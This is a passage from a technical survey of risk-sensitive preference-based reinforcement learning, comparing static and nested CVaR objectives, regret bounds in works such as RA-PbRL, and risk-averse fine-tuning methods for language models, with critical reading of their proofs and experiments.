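Where averaging isn't suitable, as in the hospital example, a designer may want a learner that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback*, gave what they believed to be the first regret guarantee for such a learner with human feedback. Zhao and colleagues followed with RA-PbRL at NeurIPS 2024. Both groups used CVaR and had to decide where in an episode to apply it.

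### Once at the end or again at every step

Suppose an agent's utility is the sum of two fair coin flips, each worth 0 or 1. The total is 0 with probability 0.25, 1 with probability 0.5 and 2 with probability 0.25, so the mean is 1. *Static* CVaR at level 0.5 is the average of the worst half of these totals. That half consists of all the zeros and half of the ones, so the CVaR is 0.5.

*Nested* CVaR, also called iterated CVaR, works backwards through the episode. The worst half of the second flip's outcomes is 0, so that flip adds nothing to the value. The value after the first flip is therefore 0 or 1, and the worst half of that is 0. With 100 flips, the mean is 50 and static CVaR is about 46, but nested CVaR is still 0 because it takes the worst half at every step.

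Nested CVaR has a practical advantage, which is that it keeps the Bellman equation and only replaces the average in it:

$$V_h(s)=\max_a\Big[r_h(s,a)+\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(V_{h+1}(s')\big)\Big]$$

Here $s'$ is the random next state. The learner can still plan one step at a time, and its action depends only on the current state and step. Under static CVaR, the best action may also depend on what happened earlier. Suppose a coin flip first gives the agent a reward of 0 or 2. The agent then chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that gives 0 or 3 with equal probability.

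| Policy | Mean | Static CVaR at 0.5 | Nested CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the certain 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Always gamble | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble only after getting 0 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Gamble only after getting 2 | 2.25 | 1 | 1 |

The mean is highest when the agent gambles every time. Static CVaR is highest when the agent gambles only after a 0, because an agent that already has 2 can secure a total of 3, while an agent with 0 can reach 3 only by gambling. Nested CVaR gives two policies the same value at the start, but its recursion also compares the options after each flip, where the certain 1 always has the higher value.

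To follow the best static plan, the agent has to remember the first flip and stick to the plan afterwards. If it got 0 and then applied CVaR afresh, it would abandon the plan and take the certain 1. Gilbert and colleagues described this inconsistency for quantiles.

Nested CVaR is harder to interpret than static CVaR. Static CVaR at 0.05 is the average over the worst twentieth of trajectories. If each of five steps goes badly with probability 0.05, nested CVaR at 0.05 depends only on trajectories in which all five go badly, about one in 3.2 million. Nested CVaR also depends on when the randomness occurs. If a single draw produced the same totals as the two coin flips, with the same probabilities, nested CVaR at 0.5 would be 0.5 instead of 0.

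Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with two policies that have the same distribution of total reward. They report a static CVaR of 0.41 for both, but nested CVaRs of 0.33 and 0.36. The printed example leaves out one of the rewards, so readers can't check these figures. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (2025) still prefers nested measures, because they keep the Bellman equation.

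### Iterated CVaR with human feedback

Chen and colleagues assume that a trajectory's utility is a sum of unknown step rewards. Their algorithm works as follows.

1. It runs an arbitrary policy once and stores the trajectory as a reference.
2. In each episode, it considers all the reward functions and transition probabilities that fit the data so far. It chooses the policy with the highest nested CVaR under the most favourable combination.
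3. It runs this policy, and the judge compares the new trajectory with the reference.
4. It keeps the reward functions that explain the answers almost as well as the best-fitting one, and narrows down the transition probabilities in a similar way.

Over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the regret is at most

$$\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{KH^3}{\alpha^{H+1}}}\left(\sqrt{HD_P}+\sqrt{\frac{D_R}{m}}\right)\right)$$

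$D_P$ and $D_R$ measure how complicated the possible transitions and rewards are, and $m$ is the smallest slope of the curve that turns utility gaps into preference probabilities. Regret grows as $\sqrt K$, as in the guarantees for the mean, but the power of α makes the bound very large, contributing a factor of about 36,000 with six steps and α = 0.05. Chen and colleagues prove that in the worst case, even a learner that knows the rewards incurs a factor of $\alpha^{-(H-1)/2}$, or about 1,800 here, because nested CVaR can depend entirely on a long run of bad luck that the learner rarely sees.

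Zhao and colleagues object that comparing with a random reference trajectory makes regret grow linearly. Whether it does depends on how regret is defined. Chen and colleagues count only the policy that runs in each episode. The reference policy runs once, and the judge sees the same recording of it in every comparison. Zhao and colleagues count both policies in every comparison, so a reference policy that falls 0.5 short of the best adds 0.5 to regret in every episode, or 500 over 1,000 episodes, however good the other policy becomes.

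In medicine, the objection would matter if every comparison required treating another patient with the reference policy, but it doesn't contradict the theorem, which uses the narrower count. A fixed reference has another weakness, which enters the bound through $m$. If the reference is much worse than everything the learner now produces, the judge nearly always prefers the new trajectory, so the comparisons give little information about which new trajectories are best.

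### The objective in RA-PbRL

Zhao and colleagues say, fairly, that earlier approaches "mainly aim to maximize the mean reward or utility", but there are exceptions. PbOP, one of the works they cite for this claim, maximises a win rate, and Gilbert and colleagues optimised quantiles in 2017.

RA-PbRL replaces the mean with a weighted average of quantiles:

$$\Phi(X)=\int_0^1 F_X^{-1}(\tau)\,dG(\tau)$$

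Here $F_X^{-1}(\tau)$ is the quantile of the utility $X$ at level $\tau$. The function $G$ rises from 0 to 1 and sets how much weight each quantile gets. If $G(\tau)=\tau$, all quantiles count equally and Φ is the mean. If $G$ rises in a straight line to 1 at α and then stays flat, only the worst fraction α of outcomes counts and Φ is CVaR.

Other choices of $G$ lie in between. If a designer gave equal weight to the mean and to CVaR at 0.1, the earlier bold policy, with a mean of 5.8 and a CVaR of −5, would score 0.4, while steady would score 5. Bold would score higher only if the mean had more than about 93 per cent of the weight. As with α, the designer has to choose $G$ because the comparisons don't determine it.

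Zhao and colleagues also require that $G$ never be steeper than a limit $L_G$. For CVaR, the limit is 1/α, which is 20 at α = 0.05. This excludes a single quantile such as the median, because its $G$ jumps from 0 to 1 at one point.

As in Dueling RL, the trajectory utility is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, and it need not be a sum over steps. So RA-PbRL searches over *history-dependent* policies, which choose each action from the full record of the episode so far. A problem with four states, three actions and six steps has 24 combinations of state and step, but more than a million possible histories.

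### Whether the split into steps matters

Comparisons of whole trajectories do not determine how a trajectory's utility is divided among its steps. Zhao and colleagues conclude that risk measures defined through step rewards, including nested CVaR in its usual form, become "unmeasurable". They require a measure whose value does not depend on this division.

They therefore rewrite the nested objective so that all the utility arrives at the end. If $\xi_h$ is the history up to step $h$, and $\xi_H$ is the whole trajectory with utility $r(\xi_H)$, the value of a policy is

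$$V_H(\xi_H)=r(\xi_H),\qquad V_h(\xi_h)=\Phi\big(V_{h+1}(\xi_h,a,s')\big)$$

where the policy chooses $a$ and the environment draws $s'$. The static version applies Φ once, to the distribution of $r(\xi_H)$.

Zhao and colleagues then prove that if the utility is a sum of step rewards, the rewritten objective has the same value as the usual one. Once the history is fixed, the reward collected so far is a constant $c$, and $\Phi(X+c)=\Phi(X)+c$, so the past reward can be moved outside $\Phi$. The proof applies this at each step from the last back to the first, where there is no past reward and the two values are equal.

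But this proof undermines the claim that the usual objective is unmeasurable. The rewritten version contains only trajectory utilities and transition probabilities, so any step rewards that add up to the same trajectory utilities give the same nested value. In the coin example, suppose the agent gets nothing after the first flip and the whole total after the second. The value after the first flip is still 0 or 1, so nested CVaR is still 0.

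The learner can't recover the judge's true step rewards, but it doesn't need them. So although Zhao and colleagues are right that the step rewards in Chen and colleagues' algorithm are probably not unique, this isn't a problem. An unknown constant in the utilities isn't one either, because it shifts the value of every policy equally.

Some other criteria depend on the split, such as the probability that any single month earns less than −10, which changes when credit moves between months. The main advantage of the rewritten objective is that it still works when the utility isn't a sum over steps.

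### The algorithm line by line

RA-PbRL adapts PbOP, and each of its episodes runs through the following lines.

- *Line 1* happens only once. The learner starts with every possible transition model and reward function, runs two arbitrary policies and gets the judge's first answer. Line 2 begins the loop over episodes.
- *Line 3* estimates the transition probabilities from experience by least squares, which gives the observed frequencies. The printed formula would instead minimise the probability of what the learner observed, which is evidently a misprint.
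- *Line 4* keeps the transition models close to this estimate. For each state and action, the allowed distance shrinks as one over the square root of the number of visits.
- *Line 5* finds the reward function whose predicted preference probabilities best fit the judge's answers, again by least squares.
- *Line 6* keeps every reward function that makes similar predictions for the pairs the judge has compared.
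- *Line 7* discards a policy if some other policy beats it under every remaining combination of rewards and transitions.
- *Line 8* picks two of the remaining policies, choosing the pair with the largest difference in value under any remaining combination.
- *Lines 9 and 10* run both policies, ask the judge which trajectory is better, and update the visit counts.

In lines 7 and 8, the learner compares policies by the static or nested risk measure Φ instead of the mean. Suppose the objective is CVaR at 0.1 and steady is known to be worth 5. If bold's bad outcome could have any utility between −8 and 6, bold's CVaR could lie anywhere in that range, so bold remains a candidate. Once the answers narrow the range to between −6 and −4, the learner discards bold in line 7, whereas a learner that used the mean would keep it.

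This happens slowly under the rule in line 4. With four states, three actions, six steps, 1,000 episodes and 95 per cent confidence, the allowed distance is about 1.09 after the learner has tried an action in a state 100 times, and 0.11 after 10,000 times. Two distributions can be at most 2 apart, so line 4 excludes nothing until the learner has tried an action in a state 30 times.

The choice of policies in lines 7 and 8 limits regret for any risk measure. Let $D$ be the largest difference that line 8 finds. With high probability, the true model is among the remaining combinations and the best policy is among the candidates, so neither chosen policy is worse than the best by more than $D$. The worse policy of the pair also survived line 7, so under some other combination it is at least as good as its partner. This means the learner's uncertainty about the pair is at least $D$. Regret can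 therefore be large only when the learner can still learn something about the environment or the judge by running the pair.

### What the bounds contain

Without constants and logarithms, the upper bound for the static objective is

$$L_G\sqrt K\,\big(S^2AH^{3/2}+d\big)$$

where $S$, $A$ and $d$ are the numbers of states, actions and features. The first term is the cost of learning the transitions, and the second is the cost of learning the judge's weights.

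An example from Ni and Lai shows why $L_G=1/\alpha$ appears. Suppose an outcome is 0 with probability $p \le \alpha$ and 1 otherwise. Its CVaR is $1-p/\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 0.4 if $p$ is 0.03 and 0.6 if $p$ is 0.02. An error of one percentage point in $p$ therefore moves CVaR by 0.2 but the mean by only 0.01.

The regret bound grows as $\sqrt K/\alpha$, so the number of episodes needed to guarantee an average regret below a given level grows as 1/α², which is 400 at α = 0.05. The bound is of little use for small numbers of episodes. For a task with four states, three actions and six steps, and with the constants set to 1, it falls below the highest possible regret only after about 40 billion episodes. Actual regret can be far lower than the bound.

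The bound for the nested objective, as printed in the main theorem, is

$$L_GH^{3/2}SA\sqrt{\frac{K}{\omega_{\min}}}+\frac{Bd}{\kappa b}\sqrt{\frac{1}{\nu_{\min}}}$$

again without constants and logarithms. The first term is the cost of learning the transitions. The number $\omega_{\min}$ is the smallest probability with which any policy visits any state that it can reach at a given step. If one policy reaches some state once in 10,000 episodes, the term grows by a factor of 100, even if nobody would want to use that policy.

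The second term comes from having to learn the weights. In it, $\nu_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that a policy produces a trajectory with a given feature nonzero. If the feature is "the patient died" and one policy kills 1 per cent of patients, $\nu_{\min}$ contributes a factor of 10. Nonzero features have sizes between $b$ and $B$. The constant κ describes the slope of the preference curve. Zhao and colleagues define it as an upper limit on the slope, but their proof needs a lower limit.

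The second term is probably also missing a factor of $\sqrt K$. The proof begins with a factor that can be this large and then drops it without explanation. The appendix puts $\nu_{\min}$ outside the square root, which makes the term larger. These discrepancies affect the size of the bound, but it still grows as $\sqrt K$.

Zhao and colleagues also give a lower bound for the nested objective:

$$\min\left\{B\rho\sqrt{\frac{AK}{\omega_{\min}}},\;B\sqrt{\frac{AK}{\nu_{\min}}}\right\}$$

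where ρ is the maximum length of the weight vector. To show why rare states matter, they construct a chain of states. At each state, the agent moves along the chain with a probability slightly above α and otherwise gets the best outcome. Its actions matter only at the end of the chain, where one of them makes a bad outcome slightly less likely.

The worst fraction α of outcomes at each step always leads further along the chain, so nested CVaR depends entirely on the last action. If the chain has four moves, each with probability 0.1, the learner can try that action only once in 10,000 episodes on average. As printed, the example gives every policy the same nested value, because its first state also leads directly to the worst outcome with probability above α. The argument works once this transition is removed.

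For the static objective, Zhao and colleagues state a regret lower bound of $(S^2A+d)\sqrt K$ and say that the proof resembles one for PbOP. This bound can't be right in general. At α = 1, CVaR is the mean, and the regret upper bound for Dueling RL, which uses the same kind of comparisons, grows only in proportion to $S$. With enough states, the stated lower bound would exceed that upper bound.

Zhao and colleagues also call the algorithm computationally efficient, but, like PbOP, it has to search over all history-dependent policies. Their method for finding the best policy when the environment is known also works through whole histories, whose number grows exponentially with episode length. They list reducing the amount of computation as future work.

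### Two simulated tests

In the first test, Zhao and colleagues compared RA-PbRL with PbOP and the algorithm of Chen and colleagues. The environment had four states, three actions and six steps. They set α to 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, and ran 50 independent trials for each algorithm at each value of α.

RA-PbRL's regret grew linearly at first and then more slowly, and Zhao and colleagues report that in bad scenarios it was much lower than the other algorithms' regret. Results varied more between trials when α was small. They reported regret curves but not mean utilities, so the test doesn't show how much average performance the learner gave up.

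The comparison with PbOP is weaker evidence than it seems, because PbOP maximises a win rate and a test that scores CVaR favours an algorithm designed for CVaR. Chen and colleagues' algorithm is a fairer comparison on nested CVaR, but it was not designed for static CVaR.

The second test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that learns to run forward. Its states and actions are continuous, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the exact search with linear models for transitions, rewards and policies, and fitted them by gradient descent. They collected 100 episodes, trained the models, and repeated this cycle 100 times, using 10,000 preference signals and ten million time steps in total. They compared the method with PbOP and with TRC, an earlier safe reinforcement learning method that uses CVaR. Regret again fell as α rose.

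HalfCheetah is a weak test of protection against bad luck because, in the standard version, chance affects only the starting position and speed, apart from any randomness in the policy. The paper also doesn't make clear how the program computed CVaR from comparisons alone. Because the implementation approximates the search, the regret theorem doesn't cover it.

Both tests used preferences that the program computed from a known reward, not human judgments of trajectories. The theory assumes that the learner knows every relevant feature and the exact curve relating utility gaps to preferences, and that utility is linear in the features. CVaR averages the same fitted utilities as the mean does, so it has the same scale problem.

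The method also doesn't solve one of the problems that motivated it, which is that some language-model responses harm a minority of users. Suppose a response has utility 1 for 99 per cent of users and −20 for the rest. If a reward model gives it the average utility, 0.79, a policy that always produces this response has a CVaR of 0.79 at every level. Pooling users' answers hides the harm to the minority before the learner applies any risk measure. To protect the minority, the developer would have to learn separate utilities for different users and treat the user as varying between episodes.

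### Tighter bounds and single quantiles

In September 2026, Ni and Lai returned to static CVaR and to the fixed reference trajectory of Chen and colleagues. They assume that utility is a sum of step rewards, so the learner only has to track a running total instead of the whole history. The total starts at a threshold $b$, and the learner subtracts each reward as it arrives.

In the earlier example, the best threshold is 3. After getting 2, the agent needs 1 more, which the certain payment provides. After getting 0, it still needs 3. The certain payment would leave it 2 short and the gamble 1.5 short on average, so it gambles. This gives the best static plan without a record of every step.

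Ni and Lai also tighten the term in the bound that comes from learning the judge's weights, from $\sqrt K/\alpha$ to $\sqrt{K/\alpha}$. CVaR is an average in which the worst trajectories get extra weight, up to $1/\alpha$ each. Zhao and colleagues' bound in effect gives every trajectory this maximum weight. But the weights must average 1, so only a fraction $\alpha$ of trajectories can have the maximum. Accounting for this reduces the factor from $1/\alpha$ to $1/\sqrt\alpha$. The table shows how the bounds depend on $\alpha$ for six-step episodes.

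| α | RA-PbRL, static | Ni and Lai, learning the weights | Chen and colleagues, nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 25 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 2.2 | 280 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 3.2 | 3,200 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 4.5 | 36,000 |

If the learner must also learn the transitions, Ni and Lai's bound has an extra term of about $HS\sqrt{AK}/\alpha$. The full factor of 1/α returns because small errors in the probability of a disaster have a large effect on CVaR. The bound still grows more slowly with the number of states than RA-PbRL's, as $S$ instead of $S^2$.

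Their main subject is dishonest feedback. An adversary sees each answer and may reverse up to $C$ of them. A false answer does the most damage when it concerns features the learner has little data on, so the algorithm gives such comparisons less weight, which it sets before receiving the answer. The false answers then add about $dC/(\kappa\alpha)$ to the regret, where $\kappa$ is a lower bound on the slope of the preference curve. At $\alpha = 0.05$, each false answer can therefore add up to 20 times as much regret as it would under the mean objective.

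Ni and Lai tested this in a two-step simulation with nine possible first actions and four outcomes, at α = 0.2. With 20 reversed answers in 6,000 episodes, final regret ranged from 2,603 to 2,700 across four kinds of attack, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version without the weights. When the learner also had to estimate the transitions, regret was about 3,600 with the weights and 6,000 without them.

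A learner that ignored the possibility of false answers sometimes had lower regret than both because it was less cautious, but its confidence set became unreliable. With known transitions and 80 reversed answers, the set excluded the true weights at some point in all ten trials. The simulation was so small that the program could list every policy, and the theorem assumes exact planning, so the result doesn't show that the method would work in large environments.

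Single quantiles, which RA-PbRL excludes, would avoid the scale problem. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) studies them and proves a regret bound with a factor of $(2/\kappa)^{H+1}$, where κ here describes how sensitive the quantile is to changes in the environment and H is the number of steps. With κ = 0.5 and H = 6, the factor is about 16,000.

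*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives* (2026) replaces the sudden jump at the quantile with a gradual change, which it makes steeper as learning proceeds. The method's regret also grows more slowly than the number of episodes, apart from an initial amount that depends on the environment. Both methods learn from numerical rewards, so their guarantees don't yet cover learning from comparisons alone.

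## 2023–2026: training against bad outcomes in practice

RA-PbRL has to search over every possible policy, which is infeasible for a language model. Other researchers have trained neural networks to avoid bad outcomes with ordinary gradient updates, mostly without guarantees on regret. They all say they aim to reduce risk, but they define risk differently.

The utility of a chatbot's reply to a medical question can be uncertain for three reasons. The chatbot may word the reply differently each time, and one version in fifty may be dangerous. Judges may have compared such replies only twice, too few times for the developer to know the utility. Or two groups of judges may value the same reply differently. More comparisons would solve the second problem, but they wouldn't make the chatbot more consistent or the judges agree.

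### Chance in what the model writes

Some developers extend ordinary RLHF with a limit on average harmfulness, but harmless responses can still offset harmful ones. If 99 responses have a harm score of 0 and one has a score of 50, the average is only 0.5.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) changed which completions the model learns from. In each round, the model completes a batch of prompts, and each completion's return is its reward minus the usual divergence penalty. Risk-averse RLHF updates the model only on the completions with the lowest returns, whereas ordinary RLHF uses the whole batch.

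A model trained only on its worst completions may never learn what good ones look like. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start from a model already fine-tuned on positive text and discard the better completions gradually. In one of their schedules, the share of the batch used for training falls steadily from all completions to the worst 40 per cent, reaching that level when training is 95 per cent complete. For most of training, the objective is therefore closer to the mean than a risk level of 0.4 suggests.

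The experiments used three tasks. In one, the model completes a film review and should make it positive. In the other two, it continues online text, some of it abusive, and should avoid toxic language. Existing classifiers for sentiment and toxicity supplied the rewards, so there were no preference comparisons. The table shows the average score on the hardest prompts, such as reviews that begin very negatively, and higher scores are better.

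| Task and model | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |

The GPT-2 figures are averages over three training runs. The improvements on the two toxicity tasks are several times larger than the variation between runs, but on film reviews the runs varied a good deal, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51. The figures for GPT-J, a larger model with six billion parameters, come from only one run.

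A higher score doesn't always mean better text. One prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continues "was fantastic", and the score rises from −2.99 to 0.69. Chaudhary and colleagues also report perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a given text. For GPT-2, it rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on a fixed set of positive film reviews. Because the model didn't write those reviews, this result doesn't show whether its own completions make sense.

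During risk-averse training, the classifier's average score was higher than under ordinary RLHF, but the average return, which includes the divergence penalty, was lower. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the lower return to having fewer high-return completions in each batch, so part of the drop may reflect this filtering. Lowering the risk level from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average score on 5,000 test samples from 1.57 to 1.76, but raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. The higher average score may mean that ordinary training had not yet reached its optimum, or that the risk-averse model had moved further from its reference model.

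The method also treats differences between prompts as risk, because it picks the lowest returns from the whole batch. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. One model always scores 3 on easy prompts and 0 on hard ones, and another always scores 1 on both, so neither model's score varies on a given prompt. The worst half of the first model's completions averages 0 and the worst half of the second's averages 1, so CVaR at 0.5 is higher for the second model, although its mean is lower.

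### One model for many risk levels

Risk-averse RLHF needs a new training run for every risk level. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single model that takes the risk level α as an input, so a user can change it after training. They also compute CVaR separately for each prompt and average over prompts, so a prompt's difficulty no longer counts as risk.

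Instead of sorting responses and discarding the better ones, they use the variational form of CVaR, the formula with an adjustable threshold that Ni and Lai also use. If $G(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$ minus the divergence penalty, each response counts as

$$u(x,y)=\eta-\frac{1}{\alpha}\max\big(\eta-G(x,y),\,0\big)$$

where η is the threshold. All responses above the threshold count the same, and each point below it costs 1/α. The right threshold depends on the prompt and on α, so a small network learns to predict it. Each round of training goes as follows.

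1. The program draws eight prompts and a risk level for each, from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
2. The model writes 32 responses to each prompt at the chosen level.
3. The program computes $u$ for each response, and the model makes responses with high values more likely.
4. The threshold network adjusts its prediction. At α = 0.2, each response above the threshold pushes it up by one unit and each response below pushes it down by four, so it settles where one response in five falls below.

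For the earlier bold policy at α = 0.2, the threshold settles at 7. The good outcome counts as 7 and the bad one as 7 − 5 × 12 = −53. The average is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (−53) = 1, which is the policy's CVaR. Maximising the mean of $u$ therefore maximises CVaR, so the developer can keep using standard algorithms that maximise a mean.

Liu and colleagues make the model depend on α by adding five sets of small adjustments to its attention weights, which relate words to one another. A separate small network computes how to mix the five sets for each α. For Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters, this adds about 1 per cent to the parameters and 8 per cent to the training time.

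Liu and colleagues explain why the simpler option of training a cautious model and a bold one, then blending their predictions, can fail. Suppose the cautious model gives a safe response 98 per cent of the time, the bold model gives an unsafe one 98 per cent of the time, and each gives a balanced response 1 per cent of the time. An equal blend of their log-probabilities still gives the balanced response only about 5 per cent of the time, even if that is the appropriate response at a moderate risk level.

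The model was tested at levels between the five used in training. It generated 64 responses to each prompt, and the lowest fraction α of their scores was averaged. The table gives Pythia-70M's results on a task that scores responses for harmlessness.

| Model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Untrained, with the risk level stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Trained only at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
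| Trained only at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Separate risk-averse RLHF model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| Single steerable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The steerable model performs nearly as well as separate models trained for each level. However, the model trained only at 0.1 does almost as well at both levels, and it beats the one trained at 0.9 even when the test covers the worst 80 per cent of responses. On this task, steering therefore offers little benefit over always using the most cautious model.

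Liu and colleagues report the same pattern for Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the numbers are oddly regular. On the harmlessness task, each of the 20 scores for models trained at a single level is exactly 0.05 higher for Pythia-2.8B than for Pythia-70M, and either 0.11 or 0.12 higher for Llama. Independent training runs on three models would not normally differ by a constant. Before this training, Llama scores only about 0.13 higher than Pythia-70M, although it is over a hundred times larger and its developers had already trained it to follow instructions.

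The film-review results have another problem, because the score is a probability and can't exceed 1. For the Pythia-70M model trained at 0.9, the worst 60 per cent of responses average 0.69 and the worst 80 per cent average 0.89, so the responses in between would have to average 1.49. Separate samples for each level might explain part of the discrepancy, since the scores varied widely between runs. Until someone reproduces these results, they are weak evidence that the method works on larger models.

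In a separate check on the harmlessness task, another language model picked the responses of the separately trained Pythia-70M models as safer than those of the steerable one in 52 to 56 per cent of cases, which again suggests a small loss from using a single model.

The method takes the reward model as given, so it has the same scale problem as RA-PbRL. If the reward model scores a dangerous response only slightly below a dull one, lowering α gives little protection against the dangerous one.

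### Searching for rare failures

A model trained on its own responses rarely produces its worst ones during training. If it gives a harmful response once in 10,000 times and writes 256 responses per round, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, only about one round in forty contains a harmful response. Training corrects the model less often as it improves.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with a method called RePULSe. They train a second model to look for bad responses, aiming at the distribution

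$$\sigma(y|x)\propto p(y|x)\,e^{-c\,r(x,y)}$$

where $p$ is the main model, $r$ is the reward and $c$ is a positive constant. This is like the formula for the best RLHF policy, but with the sign of the reward reversed. If a harmful response has a reward of −5, all others have 0, and $c$ is 2, a response that the main model gives once in 10,000 times makes up about 69 per cent of this distribution. The factor $p(y|x)$ keeps the search on responses that the main model might actually give. The main model then trains on two signals at once. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises its mean reward, and an extra term lowers the probability of the bad responses that the second model finds.

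In a toy experiment, a small model completed the phrase "This man is a" with at most two tokens, so the program could calculate the exact probability of swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it throughout training, with almost the same average reward.

Zhao and colleagues then trained two small chat models, with 135 million and about one billion parameters, on 20,000 prompts, some written to provoke bad answers. They counted a response as bad if its reward fell below a threshold they set by reading examples. For a given low rate of bad responses, RePULSe achieved a higher average return than both ordinary reinforcement learning and a version in which the main model did its own searching. Searching doubles the number of responses per update, so they gave RePULSe half as many updates to keep the total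 equal. RePULSe also appeared to resist an automated attack better, but they tested this on only ten prompts.

The comparison used strong divergence penalties, which favours RePULSe because they let all the models come close to their final performance. With weaker penalties, training takes longer, and RePULSe did much worse than competitors that had twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues also note that a well-trained model may give too few bad responses for the second model to learn much from. The second model is also a risk because it is meant to produce harmful text and someone could steal or leak it.

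### Risk as drift from the reference model

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* uses "risk" in a different sense, to mean the trained model moving too far from the reference model and losing abilities it had before. The method starts from direct preference optimisation and adds a term that compares the two models token by token. Earlier token-level versions averaged the change in log-probability at each step, while this one applies CVaR or a similar measure, so large changes count for more or less than they would in an average.

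On film reviews and on Anthropic's dialogue data, the method stayed closer to the reference model than earlier token-level methods and usually predicted people's preferences at least as well. In a test of response quality that corrects for length, its best version won 55.7 per cent of comparisons, compared with 44.7 per cent for ordinary direct preference optimisation. The paper doesn't make clear whether the opponent in these comparisons was GPT-4 or a much weaker model. It also doesn't report how often the trained models gave harmful or low-reward responses, so it provides no evidence that the method reduces bad outcomes.

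### Too few comparisons

In offline PbRL, the learner has only a fixed set of recorded trajectories and comparisons, so it can't collect more comparisons where its utility estimates are uncertain. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, point out that such records are often unbalanced. Suppose some robots take a long route over smooth ground and others take a short route over rough ground. The rough ground throws robots off course in many different ways, so each trajectory there appears in few comparisons. The learner may then assign a high utility to a trajectory just because it won its only comparison.

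UA-PbRL tracks how much evidence supports its estimate for each trajectory. A network estimates two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which act as counts of wins and losses and define a *Beta distribution*, a probability distribution over the trajectory's chance of beating an average one. With 3 wins and 1 loss, the expected chance is 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.19. With 30 wins and 10 losses, the expected chance is the same, but the standard deviation falls to 0.07. The learner combines this estimate with the Bradley–Terry model, and the better-supported estimate has more influence on the fitted utility.

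A second network then predicts a mean and a spread for each step's reward. It samples rewards, revises their total using the comparisons, and is trained to reduce the squared difference between the original and revised totals. Noise in the samples normally increases this difference, so the formula doesn't show what keeps the spread from shrinking towards zero. In a small grid world, however, the learned rewards did vary more in the risky area.

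Finally, the learner estimates the whole distribution of returns and chooses actions that maximise CVaR. Like Ni and Lai's method, it subtracts each reward received from a running threshold.

Xu and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes and on two robots, adding extra noise to the robots' movements in certain areas. The table shows the robots' average returns, which are negative, so values closer to zero are better. Each figure comes from four training runs tested on 100 episodes.

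| Method | Ant, mean | Ant, worst tenth | Swimmer, mean | Swimmer, worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PbRL | −1,815 | −3,092 | −2,822 | −4,513 |
| UA-PbRL, maximising the mean | −1,768 | −2,635 | −2,575 | −4,070 |
| UA-PbRL, without win and loss counts | −2,061 | −2,577 | −2,711 | −3,856 |
| UA-PbRL | −1,896 | −2,215 | −2,913 | −3,498 |

The full method does best in the worst tenth of episodes on both robots, and removing either the counts or the CVaR objective worsens that result. The robots also spend less time in the noisy area with the full method. The Ant averages 22 steps per episode there, compared with 53 for the version that maximises the mean. The maze results are less clear. In one maze, the full method averages −17 over the worst tenth, compared with −60 for ordinary PbRL, but the standard deviation between runs is 59.

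These tests don't isolate the effect of the learner's ignorance, because the noisy areas also make a policy's outcome more random. The program that answered the comparisons also took into account the time spent in those areas, so a learner could avoid them just by fitting the answers. A clean test would use an area that is rarely compared but no more dangerous than the rest, and measure how much reward the learner gives up by avoiding it.

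UA-PbRL may also understate the uncertainty in a trajectory's total reward. It draws each step's reward independently, so errors partly cancel over a long trajectory. With 100 steps and a standard deviation of 1 per step, the total has a standard deviation of 10. But if the error is the same at every step, for example because the reward model is wrong about rough ground and the whole trajectory crosses it, the standard deviation would be 100.

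Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the theoretical relative of UA-PbRL. They collect all the utility functions $U$ that explain the recorded answers well into a set $\mathcal{C}$, and look for the policy

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\;\min_{U\in\mathcal{C}}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[U(\tau)]-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_0}[U(\tau)]\Big)$$

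where $\pi_0$ is a reference policy. The same utility function applies to the whole trajectory, so its errors don't cancel. Subtracting the reference policy's mean removes the constant that comparisons can't determine. Suppose the answers put one policy's advantage over the reference between −2 and 10, and another's between 1 and 2. The learner picks the second, since it can't collect the answers that would show whether the first is better. Dueling RL would keep both policies as candidates and ask about them.

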